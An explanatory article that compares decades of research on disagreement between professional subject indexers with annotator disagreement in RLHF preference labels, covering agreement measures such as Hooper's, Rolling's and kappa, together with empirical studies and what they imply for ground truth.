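# What research on disagreement between indexers implies for ground truth in human feedback labels

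## What do indexers do, and what does a preference label record?

Subject indexers assign each document terms that describe what it is about, so that searchers can find it. Libraries and the producers of bibliographic databases have employed people to do this for more than a century. Since the 1950s, researchers have given the same document to several trained indexers and compared the terms they chose, and the indexers have repeatedly chosen different ones.

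Preference labelling is much newer than indexing. Companies that build language models pay annotators to read two answers from a model and mark the better one, then use these marks, called preference labels, to train the model. Annotators disagree with each other, as indexers do. Few authors have compared the two practices, so any lesson drawn from indexing for preference labelling is an inference, and its strength depends on how similar the two tasks are.

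### From a document to its index terms

*Tagging, Folksonomy & Co* (Voß, 2007) follows the information scientist F. W. Lancaster in dividing indexing into two steps. In conceptual analysis, the indexer decides what the document is about and which parts of that matter. In translation, the indexer finds terms to express the result. The steps are separate in principle, but indexers often do them together. The ISO standard *Documentation — Methods for examining documents, determining their subjects, and selecting indexing terms* (1985) has three stages because it splits conceptual analysis into establishing the subject content and then identifying the principal concepts in it.

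An invented article, "Barn owls and rat damage in Malaysian oil palm: a three-year trial", can serve as an example. Its authors put up nest boxes on half the plots of a plantation, counted the fruit that rats had gnawed, and found less damage where owls had moved in. One table compares the costs of the boxes and rat poison. The last paragraph suggests that rice farmers might try the same thing.

The indexer will probably not read every word. ISO acknowledges that a complete reading is often impracticable. It recommends checking the title, abstract, introduction, conclusion, tables and captions, and warns against indexing from the title alone. It also recommends a checklist that covers any action, what the action affects, who or what carries it out, by what means, where, and any unusual viewpoint. These are easy to identify for the owl article: pest control, rats and oil palm, barn owls, nest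 boxes, Malaysia, and perhaps an economic viewpoint.

Indexers must judge which of these deserve a term, and agencies write rules to guide them. The US National Library of Medicine, which produces the MEDLINE database of biomedical journal articles, teaches indexers in *The MEDLINE Indexing Process* to select subjects that an article actually discusses, pass over those it merely mentions, and ignore suggested future applications. Under those rules, an indexer would leave out the rice farmers. The cost comparison is harder to decide. A whole table is more than a mention, but the article is hardly a study in economics, so a sensible indexer could include the comparison or leave it out.

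The indexer next translates the concepts into index terms. Most indexers do this with a controlled vocabulary, which is a fixed list of permitted terms, often a thesaurus with links between them. Words in ordinary language can share a meaning or have more than one, so the vocabulary gives each concept one preferred term and includes synonyms only to direct people to it. In a flowchart annexed to the ISO standard, the indexer looks up each concept, goes to the preferred term, and then checks the broader, narrower and related terms nearby in case one of them fits better. If the vocabulary has nothing suitable, the indexer can propose a new term and use a more general one in the meantime.

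With an equally invented thesaurus, the owl article comes out like this:

| Concept | Entry in the thesaurus | Term assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Control of pests by predators | "Biocontrol", with an instruction to use "Biological pest control" | Biological pest control |
| Rats | "Rats", under the broader term "Rodents" | Rats |
| Barn owls | "Owls", with nothing narrower | Owls |
| Oil palm | "Oil palms" | Oil palms |
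| Nest boxes | No entry | Animal housing, for now |
| Malaysia | "Malaysia" | Malaysia |
| Cost compared with poison | "Cost analysis" | Cost analysis, if the indexer kept the concept |

A second indexer might leave out "Cost analysis", or decide that "Animal housing" is so loose that it would mislead a searcher. No rule forbids either choice. But using "Rodents" when "Rats" was available would break one, because both ISO and the National Library of Medicine require the most specific term that fits.

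That last requirement concerns specificity, which is how exactly the assigned term matches the concept. Indexing barn owls under "Owls" loses some specificity because the vocabulary has no exact term for them. ISO also lets an indexer choose a more general term on purpose, for instance when the author mentions an idea only in passing.

The other property an agency has to decide on is exhaustivity, which is how many of a document's topics are indexed. People usually measure it by the number of terms per document. Golub, Soergel and colleagues (2016), in *A framework for evaluating automatic indexing or classification*, describe it as a threshold of importance, with a lower threshold admitting more concepts. ISO opposes any arbitrary limit on the number of terms. The National Library of Medicine's tutorial on its own thesaurus, *Indexing with MeSH Vocabulary* (2001), gives 5 to 15 as the general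 range.

The tutorial includes a real example, a review article on hormone therapy and heart disease risk around and after menopause, which is indexed with ten terms. Four terms, such as "Female" and "Middle Aged", describe the people the article concerns. Another four, including "Postmenopause" and "Estrogen Replacement Therapy/adverse effects", have an asterisk to mark a major point. The abstract also mentions low-dose therapy, a class of drugs called selective estrogen receptor modulators, and implications for nursing practice, but none of these has its own term. An indexer decided either that they were too minor to index or that the general terms covered them, and the finished record does not show which.

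Exhaustivity and specificity are policies, so the same term can be right in one database and wrong in another. Golub and colleagues point out that a subject that belongs in a highly exhaustive index may count as an error in a sparse one. "Cost analysis" on the owl article is a fair example.

What a document is about also depends partly on who will use the index. ISO tells the indexer to choose the concepts a given community of users would find most appropriate. Golub and colleagues nevertheless classify its procedure as document-oriented, because it starts from what the text contains. They contrast it with request-oriented indexing, in which the indexer tries to foresee the questions the document could help answer. A request-oriented indexer working for plantation managers would surely keep the cost table, while one working for ornithologists might drop it and look for a term about nesting.

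### From two responses to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text, and its makers then steer it towards answers that people want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the dominant way to do this. In RLHF, people first compare responses, a second model then learns to predict their choices, and finally the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

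Suppose someone asks a language model how to recover a deposit that their landlord has kept, and the model produces two responses. Response A confidently lists five steps, ending in small claims court. Response B is shorter, asks which country the person lives in, and warns that deadlines vary. An annotator reads both and picks A.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual dataset entry as a triple of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. The triple does not record the annotator's reasons or whether the choice was easy, so an annotator who chose a response after checking the law and one who chose it for its confident tone leave identical records. Some datasets hold more, such as rankings of several responses, numerical ratings or written critiques. Pairs remain common because they are simple and suit the mathematics of the next stage.

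In that stage, engineers train a reward model on preference labels to score responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common method, which replaces the final output layer of a pretrained language model with a component that produces a single number. This number, written r, is the model's score for a given prompt and response. The scores are meaningless at first, but training on many triples adjusts them so that preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones.

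The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the two scores are equal, the probability of preferring A is one half. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises it to about 73%, and a gap of 2 to about 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another.

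To fit the model, engineers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice they minimise a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If A is scored at 3 and B at 1, the loss is about 0.13 for a label favouring A and about 2.13 for a label favouring B. The label for B also moves the two scores closer together much more strongly than the label for A would move them apart.

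*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives the formula from a model of how a person chooses. Each response has a hidden value, or utility, for the annotator, written rA for response A and rB for response B. At the moment of choice, random disturbances eA and eB shift these values up or down, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. A wins when rA + eA is greater than rB + eB, which is the same as eB − eA being smaller than rA − rB. If both disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the chance that A wins is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. The derivation gives each annotator separate utilities, but the reward model fits one score per response to all the annotators' pooled choices.

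Using the formula this way means assuming that each response to a prompt has one quality value, the same for every annotator, and that the odds of a choice depend only on the difference between the two responses' values. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states this strong assumption formally. Under this assumption, an annotator who picks the lower-valued response does so by chance. It also rules out stable circular preferences, with A over B, B over C and C over A, and annotators who consistently want different things.

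In the third stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Engineers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which gives the "KL-regularized" objective in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). The annotators no longer take part, and their recorded choices affect the language model only through the score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes that score as an approximation to human preferences, while the true reward remains unobserved. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, but it still uses the same difference in reward implicitly.

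### Ground truth

Ground truth means the labels that people treat as correct when they train or test a system, whether or not anyone has checked them.

In indexing, ground truth is usually called a gold standard. Golub and colleagues define it as a collection in which every document's set of subjects is assumed to be complete and correct, with nothing missing or irrelevant. MEDLINE shows how ordinary indexing comes to be used as a gold standard. According to the National Library of Medicine, people did all of the indexing until 2011, and since April 2022 software has indexed every journal, with people reviewing selected records. The current program, announced in the library's *MTIX* (2024), is a neural network trained on millions of records published between 2007 and 2022, when people still did most of the indexing. The library then measured the program's output against human indexing, so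 indexers' choices were used both to train the program and to evaluate it. Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, report that roughly a third of records still need human curation.

Researchers sometimes give labels this status while doubting that the labels deserve it. Arana-Catania, Pink and Roe (2026), in *Automatic Thematic Indexing of Large Literary Corpora*, trained models to reproduce the printed indexes to two works by Voltaire. They use those indexes as ground truth and also describe an index as a product of interpretation, with no single correct answer to be expected. (These are back-of-book indexes, which point to pages within one work, so the task is a cousin of subject indexing.)

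Preference labels do the same job for a reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cautions that they are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, because people make these judgments under instructions, time pressure and the influence of their own culture. One can check a sum, or the law in the landlord question, without consulting the annotators. But only more human judgments, if anything, could settle whether A was the better response overall.

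Both uses of the labels assume that a correct label exists and that judges report it with some error. ISO's ideal for indexing is that a document receives the same terms whoever indexes it, though ISO admits that agencies cannot always reach this standard. It treats subjective judgment as a threat to performance. Golub and colleagues reject the assumption outright. They find it in attempts to build a gold standard by consensus, which presuppose one best set of terms for all purposes and users.

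For preference labels, Ghafouri and colleagues divide the assumption into three parts: each person has a preference between the responses, the task captures it, and combining the labels of people who disagree recovers the true signal. They consider this a reasonable approximation for some tasks, particularly where one response is clearly better, but each part can fail separately. For example, an annotator may have had no preference before being required to choose, or two annotators may take "helpful" to mean different things.

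An indexer selects a handful of terms from a large vocabulary, usually under a written policy, and is supposed to describe the document, while an annotator selects one of two responses and is supposed to say which is better. These differences will matter, but the practical stakes of assuming that a single correct label exists are similar in both jobs. If one does exist, clearer instructions and more judges should bring a dataset closer to it. If several labels were defensible, a majority vote discards good answers along with bad ones, and the resulting training data doesn't show which were which. The question is therefore how much of the disagreement between careful people is error, and how much would remain if nobody had made a mistake.

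## How is agreement between indexers and between annotators measured?

Researchers have to measure disagreement before they can divide it into error and legitimate difference. They have used several formulas for agreement, and the same four lists of index terms can score 0% by one and 22% by another.

### Counting shared terms

Suppose two indexers indexed the owl article. One assigned "Biological pest control", "Owls", "Rats", "Oil palms" and "Malaysia". The other assigned "Biological pest control", "Owls", "Rats" and "Cost analysis". Together they used six different terms, three of which they both assigned.

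Studies of inter-indexer consistency, the degree to which different indexers assign the same terms to the same document, mostly turn such counts into a percentage with one of two formulas. Write a and b for the number of terms each indexer assigned, and c for the number they share:

Hooper's measure: H = c / (a + b − c)

Rolling's measure: R = 2c / (a + b)

Hooper's measure divides the number of terms two indexers share by the number of distinct terms in their two lists. Rolling's measure divides twice the number of shared terms by the sum of the two lists' lengths. With three shared terms, six distinct terms and lengths that add up to nine, Hooper's measure gives 3/6, or 50%, and Rolling's gives 6/9, or 67%. Both run from 0% for lists with nothing in common to 100% for identical lists. Robert Hooper published his formula in 1965, and Iivonen (1993), in *Johdonmukaisuuden laskeminen tiedon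 tallennuksen ja haun tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish article on calculating consistency, traces it to a definition Dorothy Rodgers gave in 1961. Rolling's measure dates from 1981. The choice between them seems to be a matter of personal preference, according to Medelyan (2009), in *Human-competitive automatic topic indexing*.

For a single pair of lists, one figure converts exactly into the other. Adding 1 to H gives (a + b) / (a + b − c). Dividing 2H by that sum cancels the (a + b − c) and leaves 2c / (a + b), so

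R = 2H / (1 + H)

Rolling's figure is therefore higher than Hooper's, except at 0 and 100%, where the two are equal. The gap is largest, at 17 percentage points, when Hooper's figure is about 41%.

The conversion fails for averages. If indexers agree completely on one document and choose no terms in common on another, the average is 50% by either measure, but the formula would convert a Hooper average of 50% to 67%. A reader who has only a study's average can convert it roughly, but the result will tend to be too high.

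Other fields use the same formulas under different names. Statisticians call Hooper's measure the Jaccard coefficient and Rolling's the Dice coefficient. Rolling's measure is also identical to F1, which computer scientists commonly use to grade indexing software against a human's terms. F1 combines precision, the share of the software's terms that the human also chose, with recall, the share of the human's terms that the software found. Medelyan attributes the duplicate names to a lack of contact between researchers who study human indexing and those who study automatic indexing. Because the formulas are identical, an F1 score against one indexer's terms measures how consistent the software is with that indexer, whose terms are treated as correct.

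The names of measures aren't always reliable, so it is safer to check the formula. For example, *Exploring Inter Tagger Consistency Measures* (Kipp, 2009) gives "Hooper and Rolling's measures" as another name for the Jaccard coefficient, although only Hooper's measure is the same as Jaccard's.

Researchers use the same calculation for intra-indexer consistency, comparing two lists that one indexer made on different occasions. The occasions must be far enough apart that the indexer has forgotten the first list. Iivonen reports that studies have left one or two months between them.

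### Omissions count as disagreement

Suppose one indexer assigns ten terms and the other assigns only four, all of which are among the ten. The two indexers haven't contradicted each other, and the second may have stopped earlier, perhaps because of a stricter standard for what deserves a term. Hooper's measure gives 4/10, or 40%, which is lower than the score for the owl indexers, even though they each chose something that the other did not. Rolling's measure gives 8/14, or 57%.

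Differences in list length can lower consistency scores between professional indexers. Medelyan compared six professionals at the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations, who had each indexed the same 30 documents. The least consistent pair scored 26% by Rolling's measure. One of them averaged 4.7 terms per document and the other 17.4. Two lists of those average lengths would score only 43% even if the longer one contained every term on the shorter one. The choices of the indexer with the shorter lists were not unusual, since only 10% of that person's terms were ones that no colleague had chosen for the same document.

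An asymmetric measure brings this out. It divides the shared terms by each indexer's own total, so the pair with ten and four terms gets two scores, 40% and 100%. The 100% shows that one list lies wholly inside the other, which a single symmetric figure hides. (When one of the lists comes from software, these two scores are its precision and recall.)

### More than two indexers

With a larger group, researchers also have to decide how to combine the comparisons. Iivonen takes a book about industrial conflict at a Finnish paper mill and the terms that four indexers gave it, here in translation:

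| Indexer | Terms |
|---|---|
| 1 | Strikes; Finland; Wood-processing industry |
| 2 | Finland; Industrial action; Paper industry; Strikes; Industrial democracy |
| 3 | Industrial action; Paper industry; Industrial democracy |
| 4 | Labour disputes; Trade union movement |

The usual method is to calculate Hooper's measure for each of the six pairs and take the average. Rolling also offered a formula for whole groups. It multiplies the number of terms that everyone used by the number of indexers, then divides by the total number of terms assigned. Because this formula gives zero whenever no term is unanimous, Rolling added a weighted version with some credit for terms that only part of the group chose. In this example, a term that three of the four indexers chose adds 0.75 to the numerator, and a term that all four chose adds 4.

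| Method | Matching exact terms | Matching concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hooper's measure, average of pairs | 15.6% | 45% |
| Rolling's group formula | 0% | 33.3% |
| Rolling's weighted group formula | 19.2% | 47.9% |
| Asymmetric measure, average of pairs | 22.3% | 60.4% |

(Iivonen prints 8.3% where the table has 33.3%. The printed figure leaves out the multiplication by four that the formula requires.)

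Average agreement by Hooper's measure is 31.1% among the other three indexers. Including Indexer 4, who shares no exact term with any of them, halves it to 15.6%, even though Indexer 4's "Labour disputes" is plainly about the same conflict that the others called "Strikes" or "Industrial action".

### Giving credit for near misses

The last column of the table deals with that problem. A strike is a form of industrial action, which is a form of labour dispute, so Iivonen counts the three terms as one concept. She also counts the paper and wood-processing industries as one. The score by Hooper's measure then almost triples. Golub and colleagues likewise separate consistency of concepts from consistency of terms. The distinction roughly follows the two steps of indexing, since people can agree on the concepts in conceptual analysis but choose different terms for them in translation.

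Someone still has to decide which terms express the same concept. Iivonen suggests widening the definition in stages, first accepting spelling variants and synonyms, then broader and narrower terms, and finally more loosely associated terms. How far to widen it depends on the collection. An earlier study by Sievert and Verbeck had merged "medical education" and "medical services" because both named the same field in the journals they examined. Iivonen objects that a similar rule would merge women managers with women drivers in a women's studies database, where a searcher would want them apart. Medelyan's more general reservation is that most search systems match terms, so two documents with related but different terms may not turn up in the same search, even if their indexers agreed about the subject.

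*Evaluation of controlled vocabularies by inter-indexer consistency* (Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva, 2011) uses Hooper's formula but counts a match as 0.5 when one term is a more specific version of the other. In its example, one indexer has three terms and the other has four. Both have "Librarianship", and one has "Biomedical journals" where the other has "Scientific journals". With exact matching, the score is 1/6, or 17%. Half credit for the journal terms raises the number of matches from 1 to 1.5 and the score to 1.5/5.5, or 27%.

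Medelyan and Witten (2006), in *Measuring inter-indexer consistency using a thesaurus*, count related terms as partial agreement. They start from the cosine measure, which treats each list as a row of numbers, one for every term in the vocabulary, with 1 for an assigned term and 0 for the rest. *Measuring the relatedness between scientific publications using controlled vocabularies* (2026) applies the same idea to whole publications. For plain lists the cosine is c / √(ab), which gives the owl indexers 3/√20, or 67%, almost the same as Rolling's measure. Medelyan and Witten replace a zero with a value between 0 and 1, based on the strength of the link, when a term has no exact match but the thesaurus links it to a term on the other list. They consider the result more accurate and realistic than earlier measures, although Medelyan wrote three years later that other researchers had not generally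 adopted it.

Partial credit can penalize breaking a rule less than making a permissible choice. If one indexer assigns "Rats" to the owl article and another assigns "Rodents", a thesaurus-based measure ignores most of the difference, even though "Rodents" breaks the rule about using the most specific term. Leaving out "Cost analysis" breaks no rule but still receives the full penalty. A higher score after this adjustment means that the lists are closer in meaning, but it doesn't mean that the remaining disagreement is error.

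*Indexing consistency and quality* (Zunde and Dexter, 1969) proposes a measure that gives more weight to agreement on important terms. It uses fuzzy sets, in which a term can belong to a document's subject to a degree. Medelyan explains that the degree depends on how many indexers chose the term, so a term that all four members of a group chose has four times the weight of a term that only one chose. If one of the four chose only the first term and another chose both, Hooper's measure of agreement between those two is 1/2, or 50%. A weighted version of the same fraction, with weights of 1 and 0.25, gives 1/1.25, or 80%.

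Medelyan thinks weighting terms by popularity is unnecessary with three or more indexers, because popular terms already raise the average agreement across pairs. Using popularity to stand for importance also partly assumes that the majority is right, because something important counts as minor if only one indexer notices it.

### Agreement by chance

An annotator who flips a coin instead of reading the two responses will agree with any other annotator about half the time. A raw agreement of 50% on preference labels therefore shows no common judgment at all, and one of 75% is less impressive than it sounds. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

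kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both annotators choose response A half the time, they will both choose A by chance on a quarter of the pairs and both choose B on another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. If they actually agree on 75% of the pairs, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the annotators can also declare a tie and use all three options equally often, chance agreement falls to a third, and the same 75% gives a kappa of 0.63.

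Kappa also changes when annotators choose one category much more often than another. Suppose two annotators compare a new model with an old one, each prefers the new model on 90% of the pairs, and they agree on 91%. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so kappa is 0.5. But if the responses appeared in random order and the researcher recorded each choice as "left" or "right", the same judgments would have a chance agreement of about 0.5 and a kappa of about 0.82. A kappa is hard to interpret without knowing which categories were used to calculate it.

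Indexers rarely agree by chance in this way. Two people who each picked five terms at random from a vocabulary of 20,000 would share a term on about one document in 800. One can still calculate kappa by treating every term in the vocabulary as a yes-or-no decision. The owl indexers then agree on 19,997 of 20,000 decisions, nearly all of them decisions to leave a term out. Chance agreement is almost as high, and kappa comes to 0.67, the same as Rolling's measure to two decimal places. Medelyan cites a general result that kappa and F1, which is Rolling's measure, coincide when the vocabulary is large.

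### Which comparisons are invalid

A raw agreement rate for preference labels is not directly comparable to a consistency percentage for indexing. The owl indexers' 67% by Rolling's measure corresponds to a kappa of 0.67. Annotators who agree on 67% of balanced two-way choices have a kappa of about 0.33, and would have to agree on 83% to reach 0.67. Hooper's measure is not directly comparable to kappa either, since the same two indexers score only 50% by it.

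Comparing Rolling's measure with kappa removes that mismatch, but equal kappas in the two tasks still do not mean equal agreement about the hard part of the decision, which is choosing among plausible options. Kappa for indexers corrects for random choice from all 20,000 terms, but indexers don't choose that way. Suppose that any competent reader of the owl article would narrow the vocabulary to the same ten plausible terms, and that two indexers then each picked five of the ten at random. They would share 2.5 terms on average and score 50% by Rolling's measure, with a kappa of about 0.5, just because they both recognised what the article was about. Annotators are given a shortlist of two responses, and picking between them at random would give a kappa of 0.

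Two indexers may disagree only because one of them stopped adding terms sooner, whereas annotators who disagree in a forced choice between two responses have always picked opposite answers. Scores for agreement between indexers mix such omissions with real conflicts over what a document is about, so they can't be used directly to estimate how often annotators will contradict each other.

Comparisons between indexing studies also need care, because the studies have used different formulas, matching rules and numbers of terms. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva conclude that most of the tests since 1960 cannot be compared on a common basis. Between indexing and annotation, it is safer to compare changes in agreement within a task than levels of agreement. For example, researchers can check whether Rolling's measure rises when indexers get a simpler vocabulary, and whether kappa rises when annotators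 get clearer instructions, provided that the formula and everything else about each task stay the same.

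## How much do professional indexers disagree, and what changes the amount?

Most studies of indexers since the 1960s have found agreement between 10% and 60%, according to Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva, who regard inconsistency as an inherent feature of indexing. Leonard (1977) had already reported widely varying results in *Inter-indexer consistency studies, 1954-1975*. Reich and Biever (1991), in *Indexing Consistency*, attribute part of this variation to how researchers defined a match, since some required identical terms and others accepted agreement on the concept.

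The range also mixes professionals with students. Several experiments relied on students, who are easier to recruit, so it is best to begin with records that professionals made at work.

### Professionals at work

Databases sometimes contain two records for one article, and the indexers who made them had no idea that anyone would compare them. Funk and Reid (1983), in *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE*, found 760 articles that the database's indexers had indexed twice, in 42 journal issues, and compared the terms by Hooper's measure. Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman (2017), in *12 years on*, give the results by type of term:

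| Type of term | Example | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Check tags | "Male" | 74.7% |
| Geographic terms | "Paris" | 56.6% |
| Other main headings | "Lung" | 48.2% |
| All of these together | | 55.4% |

Check tags cover routine facts such as species, sex and age group, and indexers must consider them for every article. "Female" and "Middle Aged" on the hormone therapy article were check tags. Indexers can usually tell which tags apply by looking at who or what the researchers studied, so check tags raise the overall agreement figure. Agreement was 48% for the headings that describe most of an article's subject matter. Two indexers who each assigned ten headings would reach that figure by sharing six or seven.

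Two smaller tests of medical indexing found slightly lower agreement. Lancaster's 1968 test used three indexers and 16 articles and found 46% agreement, check tags included. Leonard's 1975 test found 48% on 100 articles. The indexers in both tests knew that someone would evaluate their work, but this evidently did not raise their agreement above that of Funk and Reid's indexers, who did not know. Leininger (2000) studied 60 duplicate records in PsycINFO, a psychology database, and Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva place the results within the usual range of 10% to 60%.

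Comparisons between two institutions have often found less agreement. *A Study of Indexing Consistency Between Library of Congress and British Library* (Tonta, 1991) compared the headings that cataloguers at the two libraries assigned to 82 books published in 1987 on library and information science, a subject that cataloguers presumably know well. Both libraries used the Library of Congress Subject Headings. By Hooper's measure, they agreed on 16% of headings when only exact matches counted and on 36% when partial matches also counted.

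Reich and Biever compared two agricultural databases, one from the US National Agricultural Library and the other from the Commonwealth Agricultural Bureaux (CAB) in Britain. Both institutions used CAB's thesaurus of 48,000 terms. By Rolling's measure, the two sets of indexers agreed 24% of the time on 185 articles from an agronomy journal and 45% of the time on 51 articles about animal nutrition and physiology. By Hooper's measure, calculated from the average numbers of terms, the figures are about 13% and 29%.

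Agreement was much higher in the largest comparison, Tang's (2026) *LCSHBench*, which covered 465,187 books for which Harvard, Columbia and Princeton all had Library of Congress headings. The three libraries had identical sets of headings for 39.4% of the books and at least one heading in common for 80.7%. When Tang compared only the part of each heading before any subdivision, so that "Sociology--Research" counted as "Sociology", all three libraries had at least one in common for 93.3% of the books. Tang concludes that cataloguers largely agree about the topic but differ over how to express it, especially how specific to be.

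Some of this agreement may come from copying, since libraries often copy catalogue records from each other. Tang checked for this by looking only at the 67,624 books whose three records came from three different cataloguing agencies, and the share with a common heading fell by just four or five percentage points. But those books are only about 15% of the total. Copying would also inflate the number of identical sets more than the number with one heading in common, so the 39.4% figure for identical sets is harder to trust than the 93.3% figure for a common heading.

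A shared root can also be weak agreement. "China--History" and "China--Economic conditions" have the same root, but a reader looking for one would not be satisfied with the other. Tang's figures show that libraries rarely describe a book in wholly unrelated terms. This happened with 1% of the books when exact headings were compared and 0.2% when roots were compared. The figures also show a good deal of individual choice, since 35.6% of the assignments were unique to one of the three libraries.

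Agreement varies similarly when indexers describe pictures. Vaughan Hughes and Rafferty (2011), in *Inter-indexer consistency in graphic materials indexing at the National Library of Wales*, gave the library's indexers the same images and a controlled vocabulary. Agreement ranged from 10.8% to 48.0% and differed little between photographs and other images.

### Why these percentages have no meaningful average

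A mid-range estimate, that indexers agree about a third of the time, would depend mostly on which study designs researchers happened to prefer. Tonta's result more than doubles with a looser definition of a match, and Reich and Biever's 45% drops to 29% with a different formula.

Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva list several other differences among the experiments they cite. The number of indexers ranges from three to 63, and the number of documents from three abstracts to 3,307 books. The material includes journal articles, books, abstracts and images. Some participants knew about the test, while others had done the indexing years before as part of their ordinary work. In comparisons between databases, the two institutions may also have told their indexers to do different things.

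Comparisons within individual studies show fairly clearly that indexers agree more on some kinds of term than on others, but less clearly how an agency could raise agreement.

### Central topics, peripheral topics and the number of terms

Indexers agree more about the main subject of a document than about its side topics. Funk and Reid found this for both headings and subheadings in MEDLINE. A subheading narrows a heading to one aspect, as "adverse effects" does for a drug. Agreement was higher when the researchers counted subheadings separately from their headings than when they required both to match. Two indexers could evidently notice the same aspect of an article but attach it to different headings.

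David, Giroux and colleagues, in *Indexing as Problem Solving*, found the same difference among four experienced indexers at one environmental documentation centre in Quebec, who used its thesaurus every day. The centre separates primary terms from secondary ones. On a report about sites for aerated ponds, which treat waste water, agreement by Rolling's measure was 66% for primary terms and 45% for all terms. Every indexer chose terms for aerated ponds and for waste-water treatment, but one assigned only two terms and another assigned 17, 13 of them secondary. The percentages come from a single document, so their exact values mean little, but the pattern matches MEDLINE's.

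If side topics cause most of the disagreement, longer lists of terms should produce lower scores, because they include more side topics. Reich and Biever's two samples fit this well. The agronomy articles had about nine terms each and the animal articles about six, but the two databases shared almost the same number of terms per article, 2.2 for agronomy and 2.6 for animals. The extra agronomy terms added almost no matches, so they lowered the percentage of terms that matched. Sievert and Andrews (1991), in *Indexing consistency in Information Science Abstracts*, also found that agreement tended to fall as the number of terms rose.

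Not every study finds that agreement falls as indexers assign more terms. Vaughan Hughes and Rafferty found that it tended to rise. Their indexers averaged only 2.5 to 4.7 terms per image, so perhaps an additional term was still likely to name something obvious. In 1963, Painter had several US agencies re-index their own reports and found no significant difference between systems that assigned two or three headings and systems that assigned twelve or sixteen. List length probably matters mainly when the additional terms go beyond what most indexers consider important.

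When indexers assign very few terms to each article, average agreement can be misleading. Indexers for *Information Science Abstracts* had to assign one main heading and one or two subheadings from a very small vocabulary. When Sievert and Andrews compared duplicate records, the terms matched completely almost half the time and not at all almost half the time, so an average of around 50% would describe hardly any of those articles.

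### The vocabulary

How much a controlled vocabulary increases agreement between indexers seems to depend on how much choice it leaves them. In 1963, Slamecka and Jacoby tested several indexing aids. Prescriptive aids, such as an authority list that specifies which terms to use, raised agreement from 8% or 9% to 33%. Thesauri and lists of associated terms, which suggest additional terms, reduced agreement.

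Reich and Biever's examples show how a large thesaurus can lower agreement scores. For the same article, one database used "Planting date" and "Crop density" where the other used "Sowing date" and "Plant density". For the way plants respond to cold, the thesaurus offered "Winter hardiness", "Cold resistance", "Cold injury" and several more terms, which the indexers used almost interchangeably. Each time, the indexers agreed about the concept but scored zero because they chose different terms. A smaller vocabulary would have made them use the same term, but it would have been less useful to a searcher who cared about the difference between injury and resistance.

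Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva tested this more directly by building three vocabularies for information science. One was a plain list of terms that dealt only with synonyms. Another was a standard thesaurus, and the last added a definition to every term in it. They asked 54 students and nine professionals to index three abstracts. The percentages use Hooper's measure with half credit for some near matches:

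| Vocabulary | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 34.2% | 55.7% |
| Standard thesaurus | 26.5% | 31.3% |
| Thesaurus with definitions | 31.9% | 23.7% |

The plain list did best in both groups, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each person used only one vocabulary, so each percentage for professionals comes from three people. The 55.7% may be high only because the three indexers given the list happened to think alike. Second-year students did no better with the list than with the standard thesaurus. The vocabularies were also new to all the participants, and a thesaurus probably takes longer to learn than a list. Even so, the result is in the same direction as that of the 1963 test.

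Adding definitions to a thesaurus did not clearly improve agreement among novice indexers in Hudon's (1998) *A preliminary investigation of the usefulness of semantic relations*. Hudon suspected that agreement stayed low among indexers who already had a thesaurus because they understood its terms differently. She gave novices three versions of a thesaurus: a standard one, the same one with definitions, and one that kept the definitions but dropped the links between terms. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva report that definitions did not improve agreement on the full set of terms. On the single main term, agreement was higher with definitions for seven of the twelve documents, which is about what chance would produce, and higher with the version without links for eight.

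In the Spanish experiment, students agreed with each other more when the vocabulary included definitions, and professionals agreed less. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva suggest that the professionals may have been unfamiliar with the tool, or that the definitions drew them away from their usual understanding of the terms. The result for professionals could also be due to chance, since only three of them used each vocabulary. These two experiments give an agency little reason to expect that writing definitions will make its indexers agree.

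Some subjects may also be harder to index consistently, whatever the vocabulary. In MEDLINE, Funk and Reid found that articles with high agreement had more than the expected number of terms for anatomy, organisms and chemicals, while articles with low agreement had more terms from categories such as techniques, psychology and health care. Indexers can presumably agree more easily that an article concerns the lung than on which aspect of health care it addresses. The language and length of an article had no effect on agreement.

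### Experience and subject knowledge

Experience and subject knowledge made little difference to agreement in two studies from the 1960s. In a 1962 test on chemical patents, Jacoby and Slamecka found average agreement of 16.3% among three experienced indexers and 12.6% among three beginners. Two years later, Korotkin and Oliver had five psychologists and five people from outside the field index 30 psychology abstracts. The psychologists agreed 39.0% of the time and the others 36.4%. In a second session, with a list of suggested terms, agreement rose to 53% for the psychologists and 54% for the others, though some of that rise may have come from practice.

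Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva's professionals agreed with each other much more than the students did when using the plain list, slightly more when using the standard thesaurus, and less when they had definitions. The professionals therefore did not consistently agree more than the students, although all three comparisons involve very few professionals.

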